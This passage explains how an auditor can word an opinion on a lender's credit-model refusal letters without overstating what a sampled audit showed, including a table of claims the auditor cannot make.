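> The lender chose and paid us to examine the 12,000 letters it sent after refusals by version 7 of its credit model between 1 January and 30 June 2026, when the cutoff was an estimated 10% probability of default. In our opinion, for at least 90% of these letters, replacing the inputs named in the letter with the average values of applicants who only just qualified (the reference profile) would have lowered the estimate to the cutoff or below. Of 300 letters chosen at random, 12 failed this test, and we estimate that between 2% and 7% of all the letters would fail it. We also tested one letter on 100 members of the public. Eighty correctly judged whether average debts alone would have led to approval, compared with 45 out of 100 who received no reason. The lender's published documentation incorrectly gives credit-bureau records as the only data source,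 when the model also uses postcodes. We did not examine the fraud filter, which made a further 3,000 refusals, or test whether the model discriminates unlawfully. This opinion does not cover letters sent after a change to the model, the cutoff, the reference profile or the letter software.

The second opinion is much longer, and each addition corrects something in the first:

| Overstated wording | Why the auditor can't write it |
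|---|---|
| "The lender's AI" | She tested one version of one model at one cutoff. The fraud filter is also part of the system that refuses people. |
| "Certify" | She formed an opinion from a sample. "Certify" also suggests a certificate under a recognised scheme, and readers need to know that the lender paid her. |
| "Transparent" | The documentation leaves out a data source, so the lender failed this part of the audit. |
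| "Explainable" | The word has no agreed threshold. The second opinion gives the test the letters passed, and readers can decide whether it was strict enough. |
| "Every refused applicant" | In the sample, 4% of letters failed. Among 12,000 letters, that would be about 480 people. |
| "The true reason" | Other changes might also have led to approval, and an input that passes this test could be standing in for something unlawful. |
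| "In terms she can understand" | One reader in five got the answer wrong, and none of them was an applicant reading about her own refusal. |

The lender will probably want something shorter for its website. If it writes "independently audited for explainability", most visitors will assume the auditor gave the first opinion. The auditor can provide a sentence, such as "An auditor we hired tested 300 of our refusal letters and found that 288 gave reasons sufficient to explain the model's decision, but that our documentation was wrong about the data we use", and require the lender by contract to use either this sentence or the full text.
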